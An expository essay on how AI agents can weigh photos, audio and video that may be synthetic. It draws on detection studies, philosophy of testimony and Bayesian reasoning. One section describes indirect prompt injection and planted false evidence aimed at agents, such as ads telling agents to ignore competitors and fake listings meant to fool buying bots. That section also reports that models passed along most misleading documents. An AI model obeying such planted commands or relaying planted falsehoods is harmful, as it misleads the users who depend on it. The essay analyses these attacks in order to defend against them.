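# How AI agents should weigh evidence when any recording might be synthetic

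## Background: recordings, testimony and what an AI agent can check

An AI agent is an AI model that searches, reads, uses tools and takes actions over many steps with little supervision. People use agents to research questions and check claims, so agents have to judge evidence, including photographs, audio and video, which anyone can now fabricate for a few dollars. Philosophers, intelligence analysts and fact-checkers developed methods for judging doubtful evidence long before agents existed. Many of those methods still apply, but agents work under different conditions from human investigators, and fabrications are now far cheaper and more convincing than when the methods were developed.

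In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. As Ted Koppel recounted that October in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, President Donald Trump initially suggested that the missile could have been another country's, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Suppose a researcher gives that video to an agent and asks whether a US missile hit the school. The video could be genuine and show what Iran says it shows, or it could be genuine footage of a different strike, altered footage, or a complete fabrication. Each government has reasons to prefer one answer, the agent cannot go to the site, and the researcher may publish whatever it concludes.

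A recording here means a photograph, audio file or video that someone presents as capturing a real event. A fabricated clip of a missile strike therefore counts as a recording while someone is offering it as real. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or materially altered. Testimony is anything that a person, organisation or machine offers as true, in speech or writing. Iran's statement that the clip shows an American missile is testimony, and so are the caption under a reposted copy, a weather service's record for that day and the output of a program that labels the file "likely AI-generated". Provenance is an item's history: who made it, with what, when, and who has handled it since. Investigators have long used recordings to check testimony, but a recording usually comes with testimony attached, because the file alone rarely establishes where or when it was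 made.

### The state of fabrication in late 2026

Synthetic media cost very little to make. Google charges developers about 3 to 7 US cents for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels and, at its listed rates, about 3 cents for a minute of synthetic speech. *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the company cut the price of video by roughly 30% in November 2026, to 7 cents a second, so a 15-second clip costs about a dollar. Later that month Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which generates 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound in one pass. The Chinese outlet 界面 reported a price of half a yuan per second in *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026), so a 30-second clip costs 15 yuan, or roughly two US dollars.

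Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* describes a model that extends a scene in ten-second steps to a total of 40 seconds, has characters speak scripted lines, keeps a person's appearance consistent with a short reference video and upscales the result to 4K. The model also makes low-resolution drafts at a third of the standard price, so a film-maker or forger can compare several versions before paying for a finished one.

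In July 2026, an expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that the flaws people once relied on to spot AI images, such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, have largely disappeared. That month Hany Farid, a professor who specialises in digital forensics, told Here & Now (*He's trained in spotting deepfakes*) that deepfakes now evade tools he created to detect them.

### How often people tell synthetic from real

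*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures for video. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched muted five-second clips. When the clips showed a single person speaking in public, the volunteers recognised 76.0% of the genuine videos but only 52.6% of the synthetic ones. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had generated from the opening frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so their judgments barely distinguished these LTX 2.3 clips from genuine ones.

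An earlier experiment found a similar weakness and a stronger tendency to doubt real footage. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Participants were right 60% of the time overall, and 43% of the time on clips that a model had generated from a written description alone. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips as real, but only about 48% of those showing natural scenery. Designers had picked the best of several attempts for each synthetic clip, which makes the test harder than one using randomly chosen output, though a forger would presumably do the same.

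*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether people could tell genuine photographs from synthetic ones, using the kinds of still images submitted in everyday disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. The fakes came from six generators and were not hand-picked. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but on the two hardest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, they caught only 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes, no better than chance. They also rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs and just over half of the genuine receipts. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on images they couldn't decide about.

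People are much better at judging portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports human accuracy of 84.7% on synthetic faces and 85.7% on real ones. The synthetic portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, which are older than the generators whose dispute photographs fooled people, and faces may be easier to judge than cracked phone screens. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which used portraits from the same two systems, presents its results as a snapshot tied to the models available in July 2025. Detection rates can fall as generators improve, or rise if people learn new cues from seeing more of their output, so any single figure soon becomes outdated.

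How well people detect cloned voices depends on what they are asked to decide. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid that used clones from a commercial system. Participants took a cloned voice for the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. Asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. Many studies of cloned voices put human accuracy between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), but one recorded 16% on clips that mixed genuine and synthetic speech. Two recent experiments also reported results well below the usual range. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who were right 37.5% of the time and misjudged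 both human and synthetic voices, though the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of a recording they suspected, and the listeners detected fully synthetic speech at rates below chance. But they rated real and synthetic utterances differently on qualities such as expressiveness, which suggests that they heard a difference without recognising what it meant.

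Written testimony is no easier to identify as human or synthetic from the wording alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people, after a five-minute conversation, mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. Fabrications that combine video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone, according to the same report. Both video experiments above removed the sound, so their figures may not apply to video with sound.

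In all these experiments, people judged each item on its own. They could not search for an earlier copy of a photograph, ask who had filmed a clip or compare it with footage from another angle. The results are good evidence against relying on looking and listening alone, but they provide only weak evidence about how well a full investigation would do.

### An agent's position as an observer

A reporter looking into the school strike could visit the site, question survivors, photograph fragments and call the person who filmed the video. An agent can rarely do any of this. Other people or machines supply it with the file, the caption, the search results, the maps and the satellite images. Journalists who verify online material from a desk can usually still call people, but they are otherwise in a similar position, and agents can learn a great deal from their methods.

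An agent may also handle hundreds of cases in the time a reporter spends on one story, so a flaw in its method does damage in many cases. Companies and individuals run many copies of the same model, and a fabrication that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. A forger with access to a public model can privately test versions of a fabrication until one works. Using different models offers limited protection. Tan and colleagues tested four models from three companies and found that their errors in judging photographs were strongly correlated, whereas human and model errors were largely unrelated.

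In other respects an agent is better placed than a person. It can search in many languages, compare a clip with many other files, and look for the oldest copy of an image across more sites than any reporter would have time to visit. It can also apply the same checks to hundreds of cases without tiring. These strengths are useful for finding where an item came from and what other evidence bears on it, which the perception experiments left out.

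### Planted instructions and planted evidence

People can mislead an agent in two ways. They can hide a command in a web page or document, such as an order to ignore the user and transfer money. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. They can also plant false information and let the agent draw its own conclusions. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) named this an attack by content and illustrated the difference with two versions of an advertisement for £100 airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises a refund of 90% of the price after three days. If that promise is false, the second advertisement can win the sale just as well without containing a command.

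Defences against hidden instructions do not help much with false evidence. Developers can train a model to notice when a retrieved document contains an order, but a false statement looks like a true one, and a filter that blocked every persuasive claim would block most of what an agent is supposed to find. Schlichtkrull instead proposes that agents work as fact-checkers do: pick out the claims worth checking, since every extra search takes time and money, then look for further evidence, investigate the source, reach a verdict and explain it to the user. Some people already fabricate evidence for machines. Sellers on eBay, for example, have posted fake listings to trick automated purchasing programs, with warnings to keep human buyers away.

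Schlichtkrull also tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios covering charity appeals, finance, health, law, politics and worthless products. In each, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average the models included 88.6% of the documents. The most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%, and fake charities got through almost every time. When he supplied both a sentence refuting the document and a critical note on its source, 18 of the 19 models included 10% or less. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and he gave them the refutations, which a working agent would have to find itself. The experiment is still good evidence that models tend to pass along what they find but can use a check when they have one.

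False evidence is the subject here, in whatever form it comes, and hidden instructions belong to the separate field of computer security.

### Credulity and excessive doubt

Every document in Schlichtkrull's experiment was deceptive, so a model that refused everything would have earned a perfect score, even though it would have been useless in ordinary use. An agent can fail by being too credulous or too doubtful. Credulity means accepting false evidence that the available checks would have exposed, and excessive doubt means rejecting or ignoring genuine evidence that those checks would have supported. An agent is therefore mistaken, but not credulous, if it accepts a forgery that no available check could have caught.

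Rejecting a genuine recording attracts less attention than accepting a fake, perhaps because it seldom makes news. But participants in the dispute-photograph experiment rejected genuine images about as often as they accepted fakes (35.8% against 34.6%). CBS News reports that Farid estimates half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. This is one expert's estimate and can't show whether any particular file is fake. Even if it is right, an agent that dismissed all such content would be wrong half the time. Neither error is safe. In the case of the school, an agent that accepts a forged video helps blame the wrong country for more than 150 deaths, while one that dismisses an authentic video helps whoever fired the missile avoid responsibility.

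To avoid both credulity and excessive doubt, an agent starts from some level of trust in what it has received and estimates how strongly the recording supports the claim. It then examines the file, looks into who made the recording, where and when, and grades the source separately from the recording. Next, it looks for independent confirmation and deals with conflicting evidence before deciding what to report or do. The people who deploy the agent need to test it for both errors.

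## How far to trust testimony and recordings before checking them

An agent that receives the video of the school strike needs some starting level of trust in it before running any checks. It could treat the video and its caption as accurate until it finds evidence against them, or set both aside until it finds evidence in their favour. A research task may bring in hundreds of documents, and the agent will examine only a few closely. Its starting level of trust determines how it treats the rest, and therefore much of what it ends up believing.

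Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have debated how far to trust testimony before checking it. They began debating the same question about recordings much later, because few saw a need to until convincing fakes appeared.

### Earned trust, default trust and monitoring

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that testimony has no authority of its own. People believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and a sensible hearer believes a particular witness only as far as that experience allows. The best argument for this view is that experience also teaches hearers that witnesses are less reliable when they contradict one another, have something to gain or describe something very improbable. A hearer who trusted people without drawing on experience could not tell these cases from ordinary ones.

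Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If trust came from experience, small children would trust the least, but they believe almost everything and learn caution later. Reid also objected that a hearer who waited for evidence of each speaker's honesty would have to reject nearly everything they were told. People know their own date of birth, the shape of the continents and the causes of most diseases because others told them, and most of the evidence that might confirm these things also comes from other people. A hearer who trusted no one would have little to rely on beyond their own observations and memory.

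Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a middle position. She first states the default view, that a hearer may assume without evidence that any speaker is trustworthy unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. Its defenders, among whom she counts the Nyaya school of classical Indian philosophy, can argue that people gain knowledge from testimony even though hearers generally can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy. They can then conclude that people must have a right to trust without confirmation, or they would not have this knowledge.

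Fricker rejects the claim about confirmation. She agrees that nobody could confirm the reliability of testimony as a whole, since children learn language and their basic picture of the world by simply trusting adults, and no one could later remove everything learned that way and start again. But she argues that hearers need evidence only that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement, and that they can use everything else they know as evidence, including what other people have taught them. Philosophers call this view local reductionism because it reduces trust in a particular speaker to ordinary evidence without doing the same for testimony as a whole.

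On her account, to a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement when it would be true if they made it. Evidence of trustworthiness has to concern the speaker, such as their character, circumstances or record, and can't just be the hearer's prior belief in the statement. A researcher who already believes that the missile was American would be making a common mistake if they rated Iran's government as trustworthy for that reason and then counted its statement as further support. They can, however, use earlier statements that they have confirmed independently, because these build up a record that supports trust in new ones.

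Fricker wants hearers to monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence, though they can go on believing most of what they hear. Her main argument is that any competent adult knows how easily a statement can be false, and would be gullible to ignore that knowledge. The most serious objection is that people who judge by a speaker's manner detect lies only slightly better than chance, so this kind of monitoring may hardly improve on blind trust. The objection is weaker against monitoring a speaker's motives, record and access to the facts.

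### Recordings as a check on testimony

Testimony is easier to trust when speakers expect someone to catch them if they lie. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings have strengthened this expectation for more than a century and that realistic fakes could destroy it. Her argument has five steps:

1. People can reasonably believe one another partly because speakers who lie or talk carelessly risk their reputations.
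2. Recordings increase the risk in two ways. They expose false statements afterwards, which she calls acute correction, and the chance that a camera or microphone is running discourages people from making such statements, which she calls passive regulation.
3. Recordings have these effects because viewers treat them as close to seeing the event, and so give them more authority than anyone's word.
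4. When realistic fakes become common, anyone can plausibly dispute a genuine recording. After enough public disputes, viewers come to treat recordings as just more testimony.
5. Recordings that carry no more authority than testimony can't correct it or deter liars. Speakers then have less reason to be honest, and hearers have less reason to believe them.

Rini's best-known example of correction is Richard Nixon, who denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the investigation. Her example of deterrence is Donald Trump's dispute with James Comey, the FBI director he dismissed in 2017. Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who had good reason to think that tapes might exist, and therefore to tell the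 truth. Rini limits the argument to public events, since most people don't expect to be recorded at home.

To explain why recordings have this authority, Rini draws on earlier work by the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor summarises the idea that people believe what they see in a photograph unless they have a reason to doubt it. A painting, by contrast, depends on what the painter noticed and chose to show. Rini once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that seemed to conflict with her memory of the place, and a photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view. If viewers stopped trusting recordings by default, a video of the temple could not settle such a question.

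Rini worries more that people will stop believing genuine recordings than that they will believe fakes. An early case occurred in Gabon in late 2018, before convincing fakes were common. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view since a stroke months earlier, and when he appeared in a video, some opponents called it machine-generated. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

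Rini supports some steps of her argument better than others. Nixon's tape and similar cases are good evidence that recordings correct false testimony. The evidence that they deter lying is thinner, because Rini only suspects that people lie less than they did before recording became widespread, and she calls her predictions speculative. One can therefore accept that recordings are losing authority without accepting that honesty will decline with them.

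She also answers the objection that testimony has survived even though people have known about doctored photographs for decades. She replies that video is more gripping than still images, and that people could check doubtful photographs against video but have nothing comparable to check video against. Machine learning also lets forgers flood the public with conflicting fakes and respond quickly to challenges. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were persuasive partly because nobody believed that a forger could produce matching videos overnight. Now that video is so easy to fake, people can no longer safely assume this.

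### Faked photographs and the norms of recording

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that trust in recordings has always depended on people as well as cameras. A person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it. A viewer similarly relies on those who film, edit and publish videos to follow certain norms, and on others to punish them when they don't. Many people already broke those norms by cutting footage misleadingly or presenting it out of context. Fakes add to the violations and so weaken the justification videos provide, but they don't turn video into a different kind of evidence. Don Fallis also treats the loss as a matter of degree, describing it as a fall in the amount of information a video carries.

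The history of photography supports this reply. In 1869, after a photographer went on trial over pictures of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked who could now trust a photograph. Two years later Eugène Appert photographed actors, pasted in the heads of real Communards, and sold the resulting pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune. In the 1930s a historian still took them for photographs of staged events. Film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and that year the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" fakes.

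Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) treats the illustrated American newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s as the closest thing to a historical test of Rini's prediction. If she is right, readers should have stopped trusting press photographs in general and relied on the word of individual photographers. But the historian Andie Tucher found that photographers responded by arguing about what manipulation was acceptable. They began using "faker" as an insult and developed the professional standards of photojournalism. The change was slow and incomplete, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite pictures as news in the 1920s.

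This history is good evidence that trust can survive widespread fakery, but weaker evidence that it will now, because the standards worked on people who had names, employers and careers to lose. An anonymous account that posts a clip and disappears has none of these. Habgood-Coote's description of most deepfakes as unconvincing and difficult to make is also out of date for the best generators. His argument about norms doesn't depend on that description. Neither does his suggestion that people may check many sources against one another without treating any of them as the foundation for the rest. If they do, recordings could lose their special status without a general collapse of trust. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026) takes a similarly calm view of the courts, arguing that they need no new authentication rules.

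Cavedon-Taylor had earlier reached a different conclusion from Rini's on another point. As Rini acknowledges in a note, Cavedon-Taylor thought that if people stopped trusting photographs by default because they knew about digital manipulation, they would need positive reasons to think a photograph had a reliable origin. Their knowledge would then come from inference rather than testimony. This matters in the school case. If the Iranian video were only testimony, its value would depend on how far one trusts Iran's government. But a researcher who completely distrusts that government can still learn from the video by inference if there is other evidence of how someone made the file.

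In his survey, Cavedon-Taylor criticises the view that fakes will lose their power as they multiply. Several philosophers hold this view because they expect viewers to stop taking recordings at face value. He compares fakes with online trolling, which became normal but stayed harmful and grew more sophisticated. He also notes that a fake can damage someone by linking them with an act in viewers' minds, even if nobody believes it happened. Another problem with the view is that viewers who ignore all recordings also ignore the genuine ones.

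### True beliefs that could easily have been false

When a viewer believes a genuine video, they may be right only by luck. Philosophers illustrate this with a man who drives through countryside full of barn façades that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at the only real barn and correctly believes it is one. Most epistemologists deny that he knows this, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021), because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. They express the point as a safety principle: a person knows something only if their true belief could not too easily have been false.

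Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, applies the principle to recordings. In one example, a hacker adds fake tumours to every scan in a batch except one. A radiologist happens to examine the untouched scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour. The radiologist is competent, but any other scan in the batch would have led to a false belief. The example comes from an experiment at an Israeli hospital in which three radiologists examined manipulated scans. Even after a warning, they misdiagnosed most of the fakes, 60% according to Matthews and 94% according to Matthews and Kidd in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*.

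On the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's version of the principle, a single fake may be enough to undermine knowledge. He holds that a person lacks knowledge if there is a close possible world, meaning a situation very similar to the actual one, in which they form a false belief on the same basis. A close world can be improbable. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but a world in which it wins differs from the actual one only in how a few balls fell. Similarly, a viewer may be unlikely to meet a sophisticated fake and still be close to a situation in which they do. Matthews concludes that Pritchard's theory leads to scepticism about online video in general, and considers this a serious drawback because people depend on video for so much. John Greco's rival theory requires only that a person's beliefs be true almost always across similar situations. On that theory, a viewer could not gain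 knowledge from a batch full of fakes, but might when fakes are very rare.

Not everyone shares the intuition behind these cases. Cardiff University cites studies in which non-specialists were more willing than philosophers to say that the man in the countryside knows he sees a barn. The man also doesn't know that the façades exist, whereas an agent working in 2026 knows from the start that recordings may be synthetic. Stock (2023) observes that someone who knew what country he was in would probably be sceptical.

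A true belief from a genuine video can be knowledge, even on Pritchard's strict test, if the viewer has a better basis for it than the picture. This follows from the words "on the same basis", though Matthews doesn't draw the conclusion. Suppose an agent believes a video only after tracing it to the person who filmed it, and this check would have exposed a forgery. In the nearby situation where someone supplies a fake, the fake fails the check and the agent forms no false belief. Matthews doubts that viewers can protect themselves by being sensitive to dubious material, mainly because good fakes look and sound genuine, but tracing a file's origin doesn't require anyone to see or hear the difference.

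### From human hearers to agents

These arguments all concern human hearers and viewers, so applying them to an agent is analysis rather than a published finding. Reid's objection to complete distrust carries over easily, because an agent learned about language and the world in training, from text that people wrote and that it never checked. It couldn't understand a caption without relying on what it learned from that text.

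His case for trusting any speaker by default applies less well to AI agents. Reid relied on a general tendency to tell the truth, but someone who builds a web page to deceive agents has already decided to lie. Rini relied on speakers' fear for their reputations, which doesn't restrain an anonymous forger. Even if most statements are honest, many of those that reach an agent on a disputed question may not be, because forgers choose where to plant their material. The models in Schlichtkrull's experiment still behaved much as if they had an unlimited right to trust.

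Hume's approach suits an agent in one way, since an agent can compare years of a source's statements with what happened. But experience with ordinary sources is a poor guide to one built to deceive. A forger can publish accurate material for a year and then use that record to support a single lie. A good record is therefore stronger evidence when the source would lose something valuable by lying. A newspaper that has spent decades building a readership would lose far more than a website that appeared last spring.

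An agent often has no face to watch or voice to hear, and a forger can give a synthetic speaker any manner. This loss is small because people learn little from manner. Fricker's demand for evidence about this particular speaker and statement still applies. An agent can ask whether the source was in a position to know, what the source would gain from being believed, and whether its earlier statements proved correct. It should rely most on signs that are hard to fake, such as ten years of publications that libraries and rival organisations have already copied, rather than on fluent prose or a sharp picture, which are very easy to produce.

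Habgood-Coote's account of norms also gives agents a reason to consider who is responsible for a recording. If a news agency publishes a clip under its own name, staff who faked it may lose their jobs. The same clip on an anonymous account lacks that backing until the agent traces it to the news agency. Keith Raymond Harris, whom Cavedon-Taylor discusses, similarly holds that fakes may reduce the value of bare footage but do much less damage to footage that a suitable source presents.

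The fake-barn argument applies even more strongly to agents than to people. Matthews imagines twins who have watched only genuine videos on YouTube, until the site's recommendation system queues convincing fakes for one of them. That twin's past success in trusting videos gives no warning of the change. An agent can be in the same position whenever someone has planted material for its searches to find, even if fakes are rare elsewhere.

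An agent that distrusted every recording would make the opposite mistake, the one Bongo's opponents made, and would often harm people who have little other proof. Rini points out that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States have helped members of marginalised groups confront a disbelieving public. If an agent dismissed such videos because someone could have faked them, those people would again depend on whether others took their word.

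### A rule for starting trust

These considerations support starting with different levels of trust for different items. To choose a level, an agent considers who would gain by deceiving it or its user on this point, what the source would lose if someone exposed the deception, and how much harm a mistake would cause. The following proposed rule builds on the arguments above, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

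- An agent can trust an item by default when nobody has an evident reason to deceive, the source answers for its errors and a mistake would do little harm. In the school case this covers a standard map of the town or a weather service's routine record for the day. The agent uses the item without a separate check, but drops the presumption if it meets a specific reason for doubt.
- It should trust an item while monitoring the source when the source has a good record and something to lose, but could be mistaken or have an interest in the answer. A newspaper's report of the strike belongs here, as does footage that the agent has found on an established news agency's own site. The agent can work with the item provisionally while it watches for conflicts of interest, claims beyond what the source could know and contradictions with other evidence.
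- It must check an item first when a serious or disputed conclusion would depend on it and the source is anonymous, has a strong motive to deceive or would lose little by lying. Iran's video belongs here. So does Trump's suggestion that the missile could have been another country's. Until the check is complete, the agent treats the item as an open lead and doesn't count it as established or as false.

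An item's level can change during an investigation. If the whole case came to depend on whether the sky was cloudy that morning, the weather record would need its own check, because a mistake in it would now do serious harm. The rule also covers denials. A claim that a recording is fake is testimony, and if it comes from someone the recording would embarrass, the agent must check it before relying on it.

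## Calculating what a recording is worth as evidence

The Iranian video stays an open lead until the agent has checked it, but the agent still needs some idea of how much a video like that could prove. It can work this out from three estimates: how likely the event was before the clip appeared, how likely such a clip was to appear if the event happened, and how likely such a clip was to appear if it didn't.

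The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler case than the school strike. An anonymous account posts a clip in which a mayoral candidate uses a racial slur at a private dinner, and an agent has to judge whether the candidate said it. The figures below are illustrative.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Before seeing the clip, the agent puts the chance that the candidate used the slur at 2%. This starting estimate, called the prior, usually comes from a base rate, which is how common something is in similar cases, such as how often comparable candidates say such things at comparable dinners. Because guests carry phones, the agent estimates a 30% chance that a clip like this would surface if the candidate used the slur. Assuming convincing forgeries are hard to make, it estimates only a 0.05% chance that one would surface if the candidate didn't.

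Across 100,000 such dinners, candidates would use the slur at 2,000, and clips would surface from 600 of those. The other 98,000, where nobody says it, would still yield 49 forged clips. Of the 649 clips, 600 would be genuine, so the probability that the candidate said it is about 92%.

The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let H be the claim and E the evidence, and let P(H | E) be the probability of H given E. By definition, P(H | E) is the probability that H and E are both true, divided by P(E). The probability that both are true also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Therefore:

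P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(E), which is hard to estimate, and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H))

The odds after seeing the evidence, called the posterior odds, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. In the example, the prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and the likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 0.05%, or 600. The posterior odds are therefore 600 to 49, which again gives 92%. The ratio of 600 doesn't mean the odds are 600 to 1 that the candidate said it, because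 it doesn't account for how unlikely the event was to begin with.

The denominator has to cover every way such a clip could appear without the event. Forgery is one, but an actor could also have played the candidate, or someone could have cut the words out of a longer sentence. In the school case, the agent would also have to include genuine footage of a different strike. The dinner example counts only forgery to keep the numbers simple.

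### How cheap forgery reduces the information in a video

Suppose instead that anyone can fake the clip for about a dollar, so the agent raises its estimate of the chance that a clip would surface if the candidate had not used the slur, from 0.05% to 3%. The likelihood ratio falls from 600 to 10. The posterior odds are 10 to 49, so the probability that the candidate used the slur is about 17%. The 100,000 dinners still produce 600 genuine clips, but forgers now add 2,940 false ones. A genuine clip therefore loses most of its value as evidence, even though the file is the same.

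Fallis (2020) gave the general argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*. He borrowed the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals, on which a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more likely when it is true than when it is false. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) sets out his measure of how much information a signal carries, which is the likelihood ratio. Fallis compares videos with the bright bands of the venomous coral snake. Where harmless snakes have evolved similar bands and predators can't tell the species apart, the bands carry less information about venom, even though the coral snakes are just as dangerous.

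How much value a recording loses as evidence when it might be synthetic depends on who examines it. Harris (2022) points out in *Real Fakes* that a harmless snake that mimics a dangerous one may confuse a novice but not a snake specialist. Likewise, the same clip can be worth more to an agent that can trace where a file came from than to one that can only look at it.

The same reasoning applies to older media. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* observes that people accept banknotes without checking them because counterfeits are rare, and that counterfeits are rare because security features, penalties and policing make them difficult and risky to produce. Printed letterhead was once harder to forge than a handwritten note because forgers needed expensive equipment. Once high-quality colour printing became cheap, letterhead became easier to forge than a handwritten note.

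Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but doubt that the threat is serious. They argue that animal signals stay mostly honest when the sender and receiver want the same thing, when faking is difficult or takes a lot of resources, or when other animals punish cheats, and that photography has similar protections. Their argument about difficulty and resources is out of date. In 2022 they could say that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, and a lot of footage of the target. Punishment and the norms that Habgood-Coote describes still restrain news agencies, but not anonymous accounts.

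They also argue that forgers need people to trust video, so fakes would become useless if they were too common. This may limit how far trust in video declines overall, but it offers little protection in a single case, because someone who wants to ruin a candidate next week doesn't need people to trust video next year. Their remaining argument is that viewers might sensibly go on trusting videos even if most were fake, as long as the fakes were harmless, such as invented clips of funny cats. How much harm mistakes do matters when an agent decides how to act, but the videos would still carry less information.

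One of their illustrations also shows how a video can lose much of its value as evidence and still be useful. The probability that a politician committed a crime shown on video falls from 90% before deepfakes to 50% afterwards. The odds therefore fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so if the prior is unchanged, the likelihood ratio has dropped to a ninth of what it was. But if the prior was 2%, a video that raises it to 50% still has a likelihood ratio of 49, which is strong evidence by most standards.

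### Why realism has a ceiling

A sharper or more lifelike picture can't make up for the loss. Even if the slur was certain to produce a clip, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the chance that a convincing clip would appear without the slur. When that chance is 3%, the ceiling is about 33. With a prior of 2%, the clip alone could raise the agent's probability that the slur happened to at most about 40%.

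Realism used to be stronger evidence that a recording was genuine because most forgers did poor work. Suppose forgers attempt a clip 3% of the time when the candidate is innocent, but only one attempt in a hundred looks convincing. An innocent candidate then faces a convincing clip 0.03% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If every attempt looks convincing, the ratio falls to 10, and higher resolution doesn't raise it because the forgeries have it too.

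The experiment by Shykula and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strongly looking real now suggests that a clip is genuine. The likelihood ratio of a viewer's judgment that a clip is real equals the share of genuine clips that the volunteers accepted divided by the share of fakes they accepted. It is about 3.2 if every forger uses Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 1.02 if they all use LTX 2.3, which would make the judgment practically worthless as evidence.

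Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, consider the extreme case of fakes that cost nothing and match authentic media in every respect. They expect courts to handle such fakes as they have long handled oral testimony, by testing each item against its context in an adversarial process. Forgers may not need fakes that good. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that technical quality is not necessarily what makes visual misinformation believable.

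An agent can raise the ratio with evidence that forgers would find hard to supply. Suppose it runs a check that all genuine clips pass and 19 out of 20 forgeries fail. If the clip passes, the chance of finding such a clip when the candidate didn't use the slur drops from 3% to 0.15%. The ratio rises to 200, and the probability that the candidate used the slur rises to about 80%. The agent can account for a detector's verdict in the same way, using the detector's error rates.

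### Who would gain from this particular fake

The 3% in the example is the chance that someone would forge this clip of this candidate and get it in front of the agent, not the share of all online media that is synthetic. Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed content is fake would not help set this figure, because it covers every subject and motive. When Harris was writing, the vast majority of deepfakes were pornographic, and he saw little reason why they should weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech.

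Harris considers three accounts of when fakes undermine genuine recordings. On the existence view, the damage depends on how many convincing fakes of a relevant kind exist. In his counterexample, a politician's opponents plan to fake a video of the politician using a slur, then drop the plan because a genuine one turns up. No relevant fake exists, yet viewers could easily have believed one. On the ability view, it is enough that people could make such fakes. But a fake of a politician saying a platitude is as easy to make as one of a politician using a slur, and viewers have much less reason to worry about it.

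He therefore defends the propensity view that the damage depends on how likely relevant and convincing fakes are to appear. That likelihood depends largely on whether people have the means and motive to make fakes, and whether others have the means and motive to remove them. Video would keep its value in a society where people owned the best generators but had no wish to deceive. But a person whose friends include skilled pranksters has reason to doubt even a video of those friends.

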